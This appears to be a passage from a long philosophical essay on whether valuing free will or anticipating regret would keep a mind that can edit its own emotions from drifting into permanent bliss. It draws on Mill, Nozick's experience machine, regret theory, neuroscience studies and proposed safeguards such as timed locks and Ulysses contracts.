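A mind that could control its own emotions could argue that permanent bliss is its free choice, and that anyone who values freedom should respect it. John Stuart Mill considers a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he asks whether the law should enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. "It is not freedom", Mill concludes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill would leave people alone in their own affairs out of regard for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act, so regard for liberty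 no longer supports letting him do it.

In stasis, as in this contract, one decision puts an end to all later ones. But stasis has no master, and the carpenter could still be physically able to walk out. Mill was also writing about what a court should enforce. His argument gives the carpenter herself a reason to refuse stasis only if she wants to go on using her freedom, not if she merely thinks that others have no right to interfere with her.

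The usual reply is that binding oneself can be an exercise of freedom. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. People also bind themselves when they take out mortgages, marry or join monasteries. Someone who could never bind herself would have fewer options, because nobody would lend her money. Mill accepted much of this. He wrote that life continually requires people to consent to particular limits on their freedom, but he thought two people bound only to each other should be able to release each other.

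In each of these examples, unlike in stasis, the restriction serves a purpose that lasts as long as the restriction does. Ulysses gave up an hour of freedom for a voyage he still wanted to finish when the crew untied him. The borrower wants the house for as long as she owes the money. The monk's lifelong vow is the hardest case for Mill because it rules out most of what the monk might have done. But the monk still chooses how to pray and whom to help, while the carpenter in idle bliss has no purpose left to guide his choices.

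Whether valuing freedom would keep her from entering stasis depends on how she values it. If she wants as much freedom as possible over her life, giving up thirty years of choices for one last choice today would work against that goal. If she holds the common view that every free choice deserves respect, including the last, she can enter stasis without betraying her principle.

### What people choose when offered a machine

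Few people have thought about having dials for their emotions, but psychologists and philosophers have asked many people about a related choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she forgets that she is in a machine. Nozick expected his readers to refuse because he thought they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with something deeper than a man-made world. He described someone in the tank as an "indeterminate blob" who is neither brave nor kind.

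Nozick then added two more machines. A *transformation machine* turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and a *result machine* produces any result in the world that she would have produced. He thought these would disturb people too, because the machines would be living their lives for them. The carpenter's dials are most like the transformation machine. She could use them to become brave or patient without the years this usually takes.

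Nozick's machine would pass the carpenter's rule, because its user comes out every two years with her values intact and can decline to go back. Anyone who refuses it must therefore want something besides the ability to leave. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a machine that would fail the rule. It gives its user maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, and a team of scientists fires it into deep space at close to the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. The essay reports, from conversations rather than a survey, that most people refuse this machine too.

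Nozick didn't test his prediction either, but Felipe De Brigard did in 2010. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine, and then to say whether they would disconnect. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of this group chose to disconnect. Only 13 per cent did among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half did among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever one already has, which could also explain why people who haven't entered the machine want to stay out.

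His groups were small. If they were equal in size, each had 24 students, and the gap between 54 and 50 per cent was one person. Status quo bias also can't fully explain the answers. If people only wanted to keep what they had, almost nobody would have disconnected, yet about half did when the alternative was unknown or pleasant. But few wanted reality enough to disconnect when it meant going to prison.

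Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias. When he gave people Nozick's original choice, 84 per cent refused the machine. He then asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, with most of his happiest experiences in the machine. Neither life was the status quo, and respondents had no personal stake in the answer. About 55 per cent favoured the machine. Weijers concluded that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being. People may be more willing to choose comfort for a stranger than for themselves, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

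Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) changed the device instead. In their study, 29 per cent of people would enter Nozick's machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 per cent would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. This is good evidence that people want to act, since far more of them wanted help in living their lives than wanted pleasure supplied directly. But a dial is more like the pleasure pill than the machine, and about half of these people would have taken that pill. Much of the resistance to the machine seems to be resistance to tanks, wires and leaving home, which would not protect the carpenter if she had a dial in her own workshop.

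People were far more opposed to something closer to stasis. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a future in which everyone is plugged into a machine that provides pure pleasure with no simulated world, and 5.3 per cent of respondents thought it a good one to aim for. Together these answers suggest that most people would reject the end of the drift, while about half would accept something like its first step. None of the studies compared a machine that people could leave with one they couldn't, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from valuing free will.

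### When there is only one reasonable thing to do

Perfect self-control might threaten free will even if the agent never seeks bliss. *Technology will destroy human nature* reports this worry from a writer whom Sotala calls only "Scott". People might one day know the best way to pursue all their desires and have the willpower to follow it. They would then always take the one reasonable action in every situation, so they might no longer feel that they have free will.

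The writer is almost certainly Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. Sotala's essay appeared in October 2012, the same month Alexander posted a parable on the subject. In LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *[Link] Technology will destroy human nature*, commenters mention the parable's magic earring and "Yvain", Alexander's pseudonym there.

Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes an earring that whispers advice and is always right about what will make its wearer happiest. Its first advice is to take it off. If the wearer keeps it on, its advice extends from large decisions to breakfast and finally to individual muscle movements, which the wearer carries out by reflex. Wearers live rich and much-loved lives, but after they die, the priests who prepare their bodies find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted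 away.

Alexander later said he meant the story as a warning about becoming too powerful oneself, not about relying on a device. It doesn't quite work as that warning, because the earring does the thinking, and someone who made equally good decisions with her own brain would presumably keep the brain. One reader of the original post proposed a better example, a pair of glasses that make good choices attractive and bad ones unattractive. Salad tastes amazing, for instance, and a swindler looks dishonest. The wearer chooses how strong the effect is, from 0 to 1, so nobody else is in charge at any setting, but at 1 she hardly has to decide anything.

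The carpenter could do this to herself with dials for willpower and temptation. Whether she would feel less free depends on where the feeling of freedom comes from. *The Ultimate Source*, another LessWrong essay, describes someone outside a burning orphanage deciding whether to run in. This person might not know at once what they will choose, which the essay calls a "standard source of feeling free", and they could take either action if they wanted to. Perfect self-knowledge would remove the uncertainty, and with it a feeling that often accompanies free choice. The person would still have the choice, because they could act on a different wish if they had one.

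People already lose that feeling in some situations without regretting it. The carpenter, for example, never wonders whether to push a customer down the stairs. On Frankfurt's account, perfect self-control would be the greatest freedom, because her will would always be the will she wanted. Sotala wasn't very worried about this danger, and it seems less serious than losing every motive to act. But if the carpenter values the experience of making up her mind, she could lose it by using her willpower dial before she ever touched the dial for pleasure. And if she values only the experience, another dial could supply it, so that she felt free at 100 while doing nothing.

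Readers of the parable disagree about whether making one's own decisions has value apart from the results. *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the earring. Its author takes stimulants for ADHD, which help him do what he already wanted to do, and he doesn't feel that he has betrayed himself. He suspects that people who admire effort have mistaken it for something good in itself, when it was a messy tool that people needed because they lacked perfect advice. A commenter answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, "he will win more games, but he will play less chess." Another was tempted to wear the earring for practical tasks, but not while playing his favourite video games.

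The video-game comment offers a way to find out what one values. The carpenter might happily let an earring fill in her tax return but refuse to let it cut the joints for her furniture. She would then value making her own decisions for its own sake in carpentry, but only for the results in tax, so her attachment to free will would not extend equally to all her decisions.

### Purpose among minds that can remake themselves

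In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a world where no human effort serves a practical purpose and human nature has become "fully malleable". Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, and people can turn to hobbies, friendship and the arts. In *deep redundancy*, even efforts at self-improvement are pointless, since tiny machines exercise the body during sleep and brain editing replaces study. A carpenter could still make a table, but a machine would make a better one, and brain editing could give her the same skill in an afternoon.

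If she valued free will because her choices made things better, she would lose her reason for valuing it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss safe wireheading, which could be as varied as a walk through the woods with a different mixture of joys each day. For readers who consider that cheating, he offers a series of stricter standards. People could spend their time appreciating art or playing sports whose rules forbid the easy way. Climbers could already take a helicopter to the top of Everest, and they don't think this makes climbing pointless.

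Someone who wants to make a difference to others could arrange to do so. For example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and if she can't keep the pledge unaided, she edits herself to be sad. Alexander finds this gimmicky, but it shows that an agent can use emotional control to create a motive instead of removing one, so the ability itself doesn't force an agent towards contentment.

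Alexander doubts that games would stay interesting. If people fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years, and the result would depend only on who missed the fewest sessions. He prefers another of Bostrom's ideas, zones where the technology is absent and a climber who falls really dies. She might fall into a crevasse and shout that she regrets her choice. Alexander asks whether the law should allow zones without a safe word to summon rescue, and calls this a tough question. Mill faced the same question about the slavery contract, and defenders of the zone can reply, as before, that the climb is worth something to her only because she has given up the rescue.

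Philosophers also disagree about whether such lives would be meaningful. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed at the good in a way that produces something of value, which fully redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. If he is right, an agent could have a meaningful life while changing nothing. That would support the busy or attentive versions of bliss, but it would also weaken the case that valuing free will stops the drift, because an agent that only has to appreciate things has little use for the power to choose between them. Hammerton objects that Bostrom's book has no account of how to weigh rich experience against lost purpose, which the carpenter would need to decide whether the exchange was worth it.

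### What the value would need in order to hold

Valuing free will could stop the drift if three conditions held. First, the agent would have to value it for its own sake, because an agent who valued it only as a means would give it up for a better means. A carpenter who keeps her freedom only so that she can correct her mistakes, for example, would give it up if a reliable supervisor could correct them for her. An agent who values freedom for its own sake can still care how it feels. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* says that he wouldn't value art that nobody ever saw, and that full value seems to him to need both the thing and someone's experience of it. The agent could think the same about freedom, and refuse a dial that gave it only the feeling of being free.

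She would also have to apply the value to whole sequences of edits. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance today that she would leave a pleasant state if her children needed her, and that each of ten edits lowers it by 8 points. No single edit takes away her ability to leave, so a rule against losing it in one step would allow all ten and leave her at 18 per cent. If she decides at the start never to go below 80, she can make two edits, which bring her to 82, but must refuse the third. The figure is somewhat arbitrary and she can't measure the chance precisely, but a rule about the total at least concerns the ability she is afraid of losing.

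Finally, she has to protect her concern for freedom from editing. Otherwise it could shrink a little with each edit, as her concern for her projects did in the ten-edit example, until she no longer minded losing her freedom.

Formal work on self-modifying agents points to similar requirements. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the assumptions behind the proof by Everitt and colleagues that a realistic agent will preserve its goals. The agent must judge by its current utility function, foresee the effects of an edit, and have a utility function that doesn't itself favour the edit. Many common learning programs fail to meet the first or second requirement. *Model-free* programs learn from experience which actions bring reward, without predicting and evaluating possible futures, and Q-learning, a widely used method, doesn't predict how an edit would change its later behaviour. A carpenter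 who reaches for the dial out of habit is much like a model-free program.

The condition about endorsement is a particular problem for free will, because some people value freedom for letting them remake themselves. They would see a dial for every desire as the best tool for freedom anyone has built. They would therefore endorse the edits, and valuing freedom would speed up the drift.

If the carpenter protects her love of freedom by making it uneditable, she enters a state she cannot choose to leave, which her rule forbids. Mill's argument gives her one answer, that freedom never included the power to give it up, so she loses nothing by removing that power. She could also forbid herself to change the value by dial but leave it open to argument and experience, as people's values are now. That is more attractive, because she might be wrong about free will and would want to find out, but it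 is less secure. On Byrnes's account, feelings determine which thoughts stay in mind, so an agent that kept adjusting its moods could argue itself out of its love of freedom without ever editing it.

In ordinary cases, a carpenter with friends and a trade she loves may not need to value free will to refuse stasis. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine because addiction would change what he cares about, and Byrnes gives much the same reason for not smoking. Neither appeals to free will, and the carpenter can refuse stasis for the same kind of reason. Valuing free will would matter more to an agent that has few attachments, or one that expects its attachments to change and wants to be able to act on whatever replaces them.

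## Whether regret would stop the drift

Even if the carpenter places no special value on free will, she might leave a dial alone because she expects to regret turning it. Regret is a painful comparison between what happened and what another choice would have brought. It differs from disappointment, which people feel when things go badly through no decision of their own. The carpenter would be disappointed if a flood ruined her timber, but she would feel regret if rain ruined it because she had left it in the yard overnight.

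People feel regret too late to undo a choice, but they can expect it and choose differently. The carpenter brings the timber in tonight because she can imagine how she would feel tomorrow if she left it out. She might refuse permanent bliss for the same reason, but she can also turn off her regret.

### How expected regret changes a choice

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put this into a formula in *Regret Theory* (1982). To the usual expected value they add a term that compares each outcome with what the other option would have brought. For a choice between options A and B, a simple version is

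value of A = Σ p × [ a + R(a − b) ]

Here p is the probability of a possible state of the world, a is what A brings in that state, b is what B would have brought, and Σ means the sum over all the states. R is negative when a is smaller than b, which represents regret, and positive when a is larger, which is called rejoicing.

Suppose the carpenter has hit her thumb and is deciding whether to keep working. There is a 90 per cent chance the thumb is only bruised and a 10 per cent chance it is cracked. Working gains her 10 points if it is bruised and loses her 80 if it is cracked, while resting gives her 0 either way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she never rejoices and that her regret is the shortfall squared, then divided by 100.

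| | Working | Resting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without regret | +1.0 | 0 |
| Regret if the thumb is bruised | 0 | 1 |
| Regret if the thumb is cracked | 64 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Expected value with regret | −5.4 | −0.9 |

Regret makes her rest when she would otherwise keep working, because it grows with the square of the shortfall. If it were proportional to the shortfall, it would never change which option ranked higher. David Bell proposed a similar theory in the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, which describes people who give up some money to avoid regret.

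On these numbers, she also has a reason to get rid of regret, because her best option is worth −0.9 with it and +1 without it. But that assumes she has judged the risk correctly. If she has underestimated it and the chance of a crack is really 20 per cent, working is worth −8 even before counting regret, and her fear of regret would have kept her from choosing it.

Expecting regret doesn't always lead to restraint, either. According to *Repenting Hyperopia*, a study of consumers, people who think about how they will feel soon afterwards tend to choose the virtuous option, while people who think about the distant future tend to indulge themselves. Guilt about a luxury fades, but the feeling of having missed out persists and often grows. The carpenter may therefore leave the pleasure dial alone if she imagines her regret tomorrow morning, but turn it up if she imagines being 80 and looking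 back on decades of unnecessary gloom.

### Patients who felt no regret

Brain damage can remove regret while leaving other feelings in place. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. Each participant repeatedly chose between two wheels of fortune on a screen. Each wheel had two sectors that stood for winning or losing 50 or 200 units of money, and a sector's size showed how likely that result was.

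In some rounds, participants saw only where the arrow stopped on the wheel they had chosen, so they could be disappointed. In others, they also saw what the other wheel would have paid, so they could feel regret. After each spin, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to +50 (extremely happy).

The healthy participants felt bad about losing 50 if the other wheel would have won them 200, but roughly indifferent if it would have lost them 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy when the other wheel would have won them more. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, but the other wheel's result did not affect how they felt. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reacted much like the healthy participants.

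When choosing, healthy participants considered both a wheel's expected value and the regret it might bring, while the orbitofrontal patients considered only expected value. On average, the healthy participants won about 367 units and the patients lost 110. The healthy participants won most of that money in the rounds where they saw both wheels, but seeing both didn't help the patients.

The patients' losses are weak evidence that people without regret choose badly in general. The researchers made the wheel with the higher expected value win less often, to give participants enough unpleasant results. The patients chose by expected value, as textbooks recommend, in a game where that rule tended to fail. The study also had only five such patients. Their injuries covered several areas in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, so they may have lost more than regret.

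The study suggests that someone can lose regret and still care about results. The patients watched their piles of coins grow and shrink, and they wanted to win. If the carpenter turned off only her regret, she might still want to make good tables but learn less from the tables she could have made.

### Three tests

Suppose that after ten years in bliss the carpenter has no regrets. If she can still feel regret, its absence is some evidence that she chose well. Suppose she would feel regret after 80 per cent of bad choices and 10 per cent of good ones, and that she began by thinking this choice was equally likely to be good or bad. The absence of regret then raises the chance that she chose well from 50 to about 82 per cent. But if she has set her regret to zero, she would feel none after any choice, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

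Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that would lead her to make choices that seriously harmed her, but would also make her happy with those choices and glad that she had taken it. Knowing that she would be glad gives her no reason to take the drug.

Harman also argues that gladness can be entirely reasonable without justifying the choice. A fourteen-year-old who has a child will probably love the child and rightly be glad it exists. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason, and she would do better to wait. Similarly, someone who joins the army reserves may come to value the toughness and respect for authority that the reserves instilled. Harman does accept some reasoning from predicted gladness. She stayed in to work on a paper because she knew she would be glad she had, and she considers that good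 reasoning because her gladness was a sign that working was the better choice.

An agent could use regret to judge an edit in at least three ways.

- *Regret afterwards.* Does the edited agent feel regret?
- *Expected regret.* Before making the edit, does the agent expect to feel regret later?
- *The unedited copy.* Suppose someone copied the agent's mind after it decided on the edit but before the edit took effect. Would the copy feel regret on seeing the result?

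A fully blissful agent passes the test of regret afterwards whatever it has lost, because it has no painful feelings. The test of expected regret is barely stricter, even though the agent applies it with its present mind, because the result depends on a forecast of later feelings. If the carpenter knows that she will turn off her regret, she will correctly predict that she won't feel any, so she would fail only if she forgot about the dial. Only the unedited copy can judge against bliss without being wrong about what the blissful agent will feel.

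The series of ten edits described earlier, and the removal of the carpenter's self-contempt, show how the tests can differ.

| Test | Ten edits that end near bliss | Removing self-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Regret afterwards | None, if she has turned regret off | None |
| Expected regret | None, if she foresees this | None, if she foresees the relief |
| Unedited copy | Strong, since the series scores −3.2 by her original values | Possible, but mistaken |

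The copy has to be made before the first edit. If the carpenter made a fresh copy before each edit, every copy would approve of the next step, just as she did. The copy can also be wrong, because it keeps whatever was distorted in the original. A copy that despises itself might see the carpenter's contentment as mere complacency. Its regret would count for more if the copy still felt it after a month of watching her work and talking to her friends.

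The test of the unedited copy is close to judging by present values. Regret adds attention to a particular decision and a feeling of responsibility for it. The carpenter can try to imagine the copy's reaction before she starts editing. After the tenth edit, she could still predict that reaction accurately, but it would no longer trouble her much.

### Keeping a resolution under temptation

Regret might help the carpenter keep a limit more than it would help her choose one. Suppose she resolves never to set her pleasure above 70, but on a dull evening she would rather have 80, just this once. It seems odd that she could be rationally required to keep a resolution she now prefers to break.

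The philosopher Michael Bratman offered a solution in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, first published in 1998. Under his *no-regret condition*, it can be rational for someone to resist the temptation to abandon a plan if she would later be glad she had kept to it and would regret having abandoned it.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman applies this to someone who limits himself to one glass of wine at dinner so that he can work afterwards. When offered a second glass, he briefly values it more than his evening's work, but he knows he would later regret drinking it. Bratman argues that people who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later, so the expected regret can undermine the passing preference for wine.

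The carpenter's dial can make the second part of the condition false. If she sets her pleasure to 80 and her regret to 0, she won't regret breaking her resolution. Knowing she could do this is enough to weaken her restraint, even if she never touches the dial, whereas in "Crash Space" the guilt has to be dampened first.

But she may still have a good reason to keep the resolution. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) tests Bratman's condition on the lovers in *Doctor Zhivago*. Yuri commits himself to Tonia when he is with her and to Lara when he is with Lara, until nobody trusts him. It would be rational for him to choose one of them and stay with her. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret either choice, so the second part of the condition fails. The blissful carpenter likewise wouldn't regret breaking her limit, but the children she would neglect still give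 her a reason to keep it.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, raises the opposite objection, that someone can meet the condition for the wrong reasons. He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. You can foresee that by noon you will have no reason to drink it, so it seems impossible to form the intention sincerely.

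Hinchman then supposes that you have an important lecture to prepare, and that reopening the question would be worse for you than the illness. You would now be glad to have followed through without thinking, and would regret having stopped to reconsider, so both parts of Bratman's condition hold. He argues that you still couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin, because your lack of regret has nothing to do with your reason for forming it.

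The carpenter can add regret as easily as she can remove it. She could resolve to stay at 100 for ever and set her dials to make her feel regret whenever she dropped below it. Staying in bliss would then meet both parts of the condition, although she would have no better reason to stay there than before. Her regret should count in favour of a plan only if it comes from the reasons for the plan.

Bratman's account favours keeping regret, since it helps a planner resist temptations she would otherwise give in to. He also argues, without relying on regret, that a general policy that organises someone's conduct over years has a better claim to represent where she stands than a preference that lasts one evening. This argument would help the carpenter on the first dull evening, but it would help less after the tenth edit, when her preference for bliss has become a lasting policy with a similar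 claim.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. In her best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say they love it and would never go back. But they can't explain what it is like to someone who hasn't tried it, and they are judging as vampires. You can't know how good the new life would feel, and living it would change the preferences you judge it by. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

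A year with every pleasure at 100 might also be impossible to imagine before living it. The carpenter then couldn't forecast her regret, even if she promised to leave the regret dial alone. Paul's argument also somewhat weakens the unedited copy's judgment, because the copy has never felt such bliss and would condemn it partly in ignorance. But the copy can still see unfinished tables and neglected children, and it doesn't have to know what bliss is like to judge those.

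Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. On this view, the carpenter could try living without regret out of curiosity. A trial month would teach her more than a permanent change, because she could compare life with and without regret. But if she needs regret to notice what went wrong, she might find nothing to complain about at the end of the month and make the change permanent. She would learn more by turning her regret back on before she judged the month.

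In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studies how people's preferences shrink to fit what is available without their noticing. The title refers to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts this unnoticed adjustment with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended, which he considers more compatible with autonomy. The carpenter's drift falls between the two, since she makes each edit deliberately but never decides on the overall change.

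Bovens (2021) notes in *Self-Management* that versions of the fable differ in what the fox changes. In one he loses his taste for grapes, in others he comes to believe these grapes are unripe, and in still others he decides that grapes are food for the lower classes. The carpenter could respond to a lost commission in any of these ways. She could stop wanting such work, persuade herself that the customer would never have paid, or tell herself that small jobs suit an honest craftswoman better. With a dial she wouldn't need to do any of this, because she could just stop minding the loss.

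How sensible that is depends on whether she can still do something about the loss. Bovens warns that someone who adapts skilfully to low pay may never ask for a raise, but he thinks adapting is often the best response to a situation that nobody can change. So the carpenter has good reason to soften her regret over a table that burned ten years ago. If she could still call the customer and apologise, she should leave the regret alone until she has done so. The case against removing her whole capacity for regret is that she can't know in advance which regrets will be useless.

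### What it costs to keep regret

The pain of regret can be far out of proportion to anything a person learns from it. Camille and colleagues mention a man from Liverpool who played the same lottery numbers every week and killed himself after seeing them come up when his ticket had expired. The only useful lesson he could have drawn was to renew his ticket on time.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. If the carpenter accepts a treatment that works 95 times in 100 and hers is one of the five failures, she may regret a choice that she should make again. Judging a decision by whether another choice would have turned out better tends to count against good decisions followed by bad luck. A gambler who switches wheels because the other one has just won may be learning nothing.

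She could treat regret like an alarm, feeling it until she has worked out what she should have done and then turning it down. This would remove most of the suffering, but it is riskier than dismissing pain. She can use an X-ray to check whether her thumb is cracked, and the result doesn't depend on how much she wants to work. She has no similar check on whether a year of leisure was a mistake, because that depends partly on her values, which the edits may have changed.

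### Whether a painless judgement could do the work

Much of regret's usefulness seems to come from the comparison, not the pain. The carpenter could think "I should have let the glue dry for another day" without suffering, and wait longer next time. Some poker programs learn in roughly this way, using a calculation that doesn't require pain. After each practice hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative action, a difference that programmers call regret. If raising would have won 30 more chips in total over many hands, and calling 10 more, the program will then raise three times as often as it calls in the same situation.

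The number changes how the program plays because a fixed rule uses it to make the next choice. A person has no such rule, and information alone may not be enough to change what they choose. Camille's team checked that the patients had correctly registered the result on each wheel, but seeing what they had missed affected neither their feelings nor their later choices. However, the patients may never have judged that they had made a mistake, and often they hadn't made one. Nobody asked them to use the comparison deliberately either, so the study doesn't show that a painless judgement of error would be useless to someone trying to learn from it.

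For most people, such a judgement probably motivates them because they care about what went wrong. A carpenter who wants good tables has a reason to wait for the glue to dry whether or not her last mistake still stings. If Byrnes is right that a thought needs some valence to guide action, the judgement would need some too. But valence in his sense doesn't have to hurt, so it might be possible to keep the motivation and lose most of the pain. Pearce's gradients would preserve motivation in another way, by making a mistake feel slightly less wonderful than a success.

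Both would depend on values the carpenter can edit. The damage the ten edits do to her projects counts for 5.2 points by her original weights, but only 0.6 by her final ones. She could judge with perfect accuracy that her furniture had got worse and still have almost no motive to improve it.

Leaving the capacity for regret unchanged wouldn't stop the drift either, because what an agent regrets depends on what it cares about now. After the tenth edit, a carpenter who could still feel regret fully would mostly regret the pleasure she had missed by starting so late. To bring her back, the edits would have to be judged mistaken by her original priorities, and something other than her current wishes would have to act on that judgement.

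## Safeguards that have been proposed

The carpenter could act on that judgement by setting a timed lock before she touches a dial. The lock would return every feeling to its old setting after a month, whatever she wants by then. Other proposals rely on a guardian, a supervising program, a different design for pleasure, or a world government. A safeguard can help when she is about to accept an edit with hidden drawbacks, when one edit is about to lead to another, or when she is in bliss and no longer wants to leave. Most safeguards give someone or something the power to overrule her.

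### Trial changes with a locked return

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* (2009) ends by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones. One reader had no answer but suggested experimenting with a safety switch. A person would change their emotions for an hour, a year or even a century, and could not extend the trial once it had begun. They would then return to their original state, with their memories as intact as possible, and decide whether to make the change permanent.

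A pain dial that returned to normal every hour would give the carpenter nearly all the protection she needs for a sore thumb. She would get relief, and the pain could still warn her if the injury got worse.

A trial of greater happiness is riskier, and she must return to the same starting point each time. If she keeps each edit after its trial and uses the result as her new starting point, the timer will return her to a state that has already drifted, and all ten edits in the earlier example will still pass.

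Memories of bliss could also bias her verdict. After a month at 95, her usual 50 may feel like a loss. On Byrnes's account, an unexpectedly large reward creates a new desire, and Synofzik's patient asked for a higher voltage the day after he briefly felt 4 volts. Even a slight bias could change her decision. With her original weights, the second edit is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04. If her memories lowered the weight on her projects from 0.80 to 0.76, the edit would be worth 0.24 − 0.76 × 0.3 = +0.01, and she would accept it. Her memories could also bias her against bliss, since Asparouhova lost interest in jhana within days.

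The carpenter could erase the memories, but then she would learn nothing from the trial. She would do better to keep a record of the tables she finished and the calls she made to her children, and wait a few weeks before deciding. A deeper difficulty, according to Yudkowsky, is that a memory is a pattern recorded for particular brain circuits, so someone whose circuits have changed may be unable to relive it or may recoil from it. He suggests that a mind might have to keep both sets of circuits to understand its own past, which would make it more complicated than either version alone.

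He also asks why a past self's wish to return should bind the present self. A carpenter three weeks into bliss might well say the lock imprisons her. But if it brings her back, she can still choose bliss again, whereas without it she may never choose to return. The reader who proposed the switch admitted that it guarantees nothing, since a person restored to their original state might still choose something they believed was wrong.

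### Going slowly

Yudkowsky advises creating new emotions with superintelligent help, and "slowly and conservatively even then", according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions*. In his essay, he warns, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." He doesn't want human emotions to stay the same forever, but he expects that replacing them at random would usually make things worse.

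Waiting between changes to one's emotions gives hidden drawbacks time to appear. If a carpenter switches off pain and working without it wears out a joint in six months, a carpenter who waits a year between changes will find out before making the next one, while one who makes a change every week will have made about 25 more by then.

Slowing the edits down does much less to stop drift. Ten edits spread over ten years leave the carpenter with the same priorities as ten edits in ten weeks, unless something along the way compares her with the person she was at the start. The slower pace may even make that comparison harder, because she will also have changed for ordinary reasons.

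Gradual change is also risky. Yudkowsky points out that brains evolved to work as wholes, and that the stages halfway between one design and another never went through natural selection. If the carpenter slowly replaced her pain with dips in pleasure, she might spend several years with neither one properly warning her of harm.

A superintelligent helper would make such mistakes less likely, but someone would first have to build one with the right goals. Yudkowsky calls growing up "a grownup-level problem", because doing it safely takes mature judgement that people don't yet have.

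### Precommitment and guardians

The closest real example of a binding arrangement is psychiatry's *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, which supporters have promoted since the 1970s for people whose severe mental illness comes in episodes. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a member of the treatment team sign it. The patient agrees to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis and cannot withdraw that agreement during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

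Bipolar disorder is a useful comparison because someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and see no need for help. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports a British survey in which about four in five of the people who explained their views supported such directives. The main worry it describes is how to be sure, when doctors step in early, that a patient has lost the capacity to decide.

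That worry is greater for the carpenter because her bliss may never end, whereas a patient can say after a manic episode whether the treatment was right. She might also pass any test of mental capacity, since she could understand an offer to bring her back and still refuse it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects to enforcing such contracts on patients who may still be competent at the time.

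Her contract would therefore need a trigger that other people can observe, such as two months without a delivery or a call to her children. Suppose 1,000 people sign similar contracts and 50 fall into stasis. If the trigger catches 90 per cent of those 50, it brings back 45 people. If it also goes off for 5 per cent of the other 950, it intervenes with about 48 people who were only grieving or on a long holiday, so slightly more than half of the interventions would be mistakes.

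Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) suggests a "safety pact" that doesn't require anyone to lose a capacity. A person gives someone she trusts the authority to undo her self-modifications if they have changed her in ways she would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint an unedited copy of itself, like the one used as a test in the section on regret, and give it a limited period in which to reverse the changes.

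A copy that goes on living will also change. If someone froze it and woke it once a year, it would keep its old values but know less and less about the carpenter's life. Human guardians may die, buy dials of their own, or give in. If Portenoy's patient had made a directive she couldn't withdraw, her family would at least have had grounds to refuse when she demanded her stimulator back.

### A supervising program

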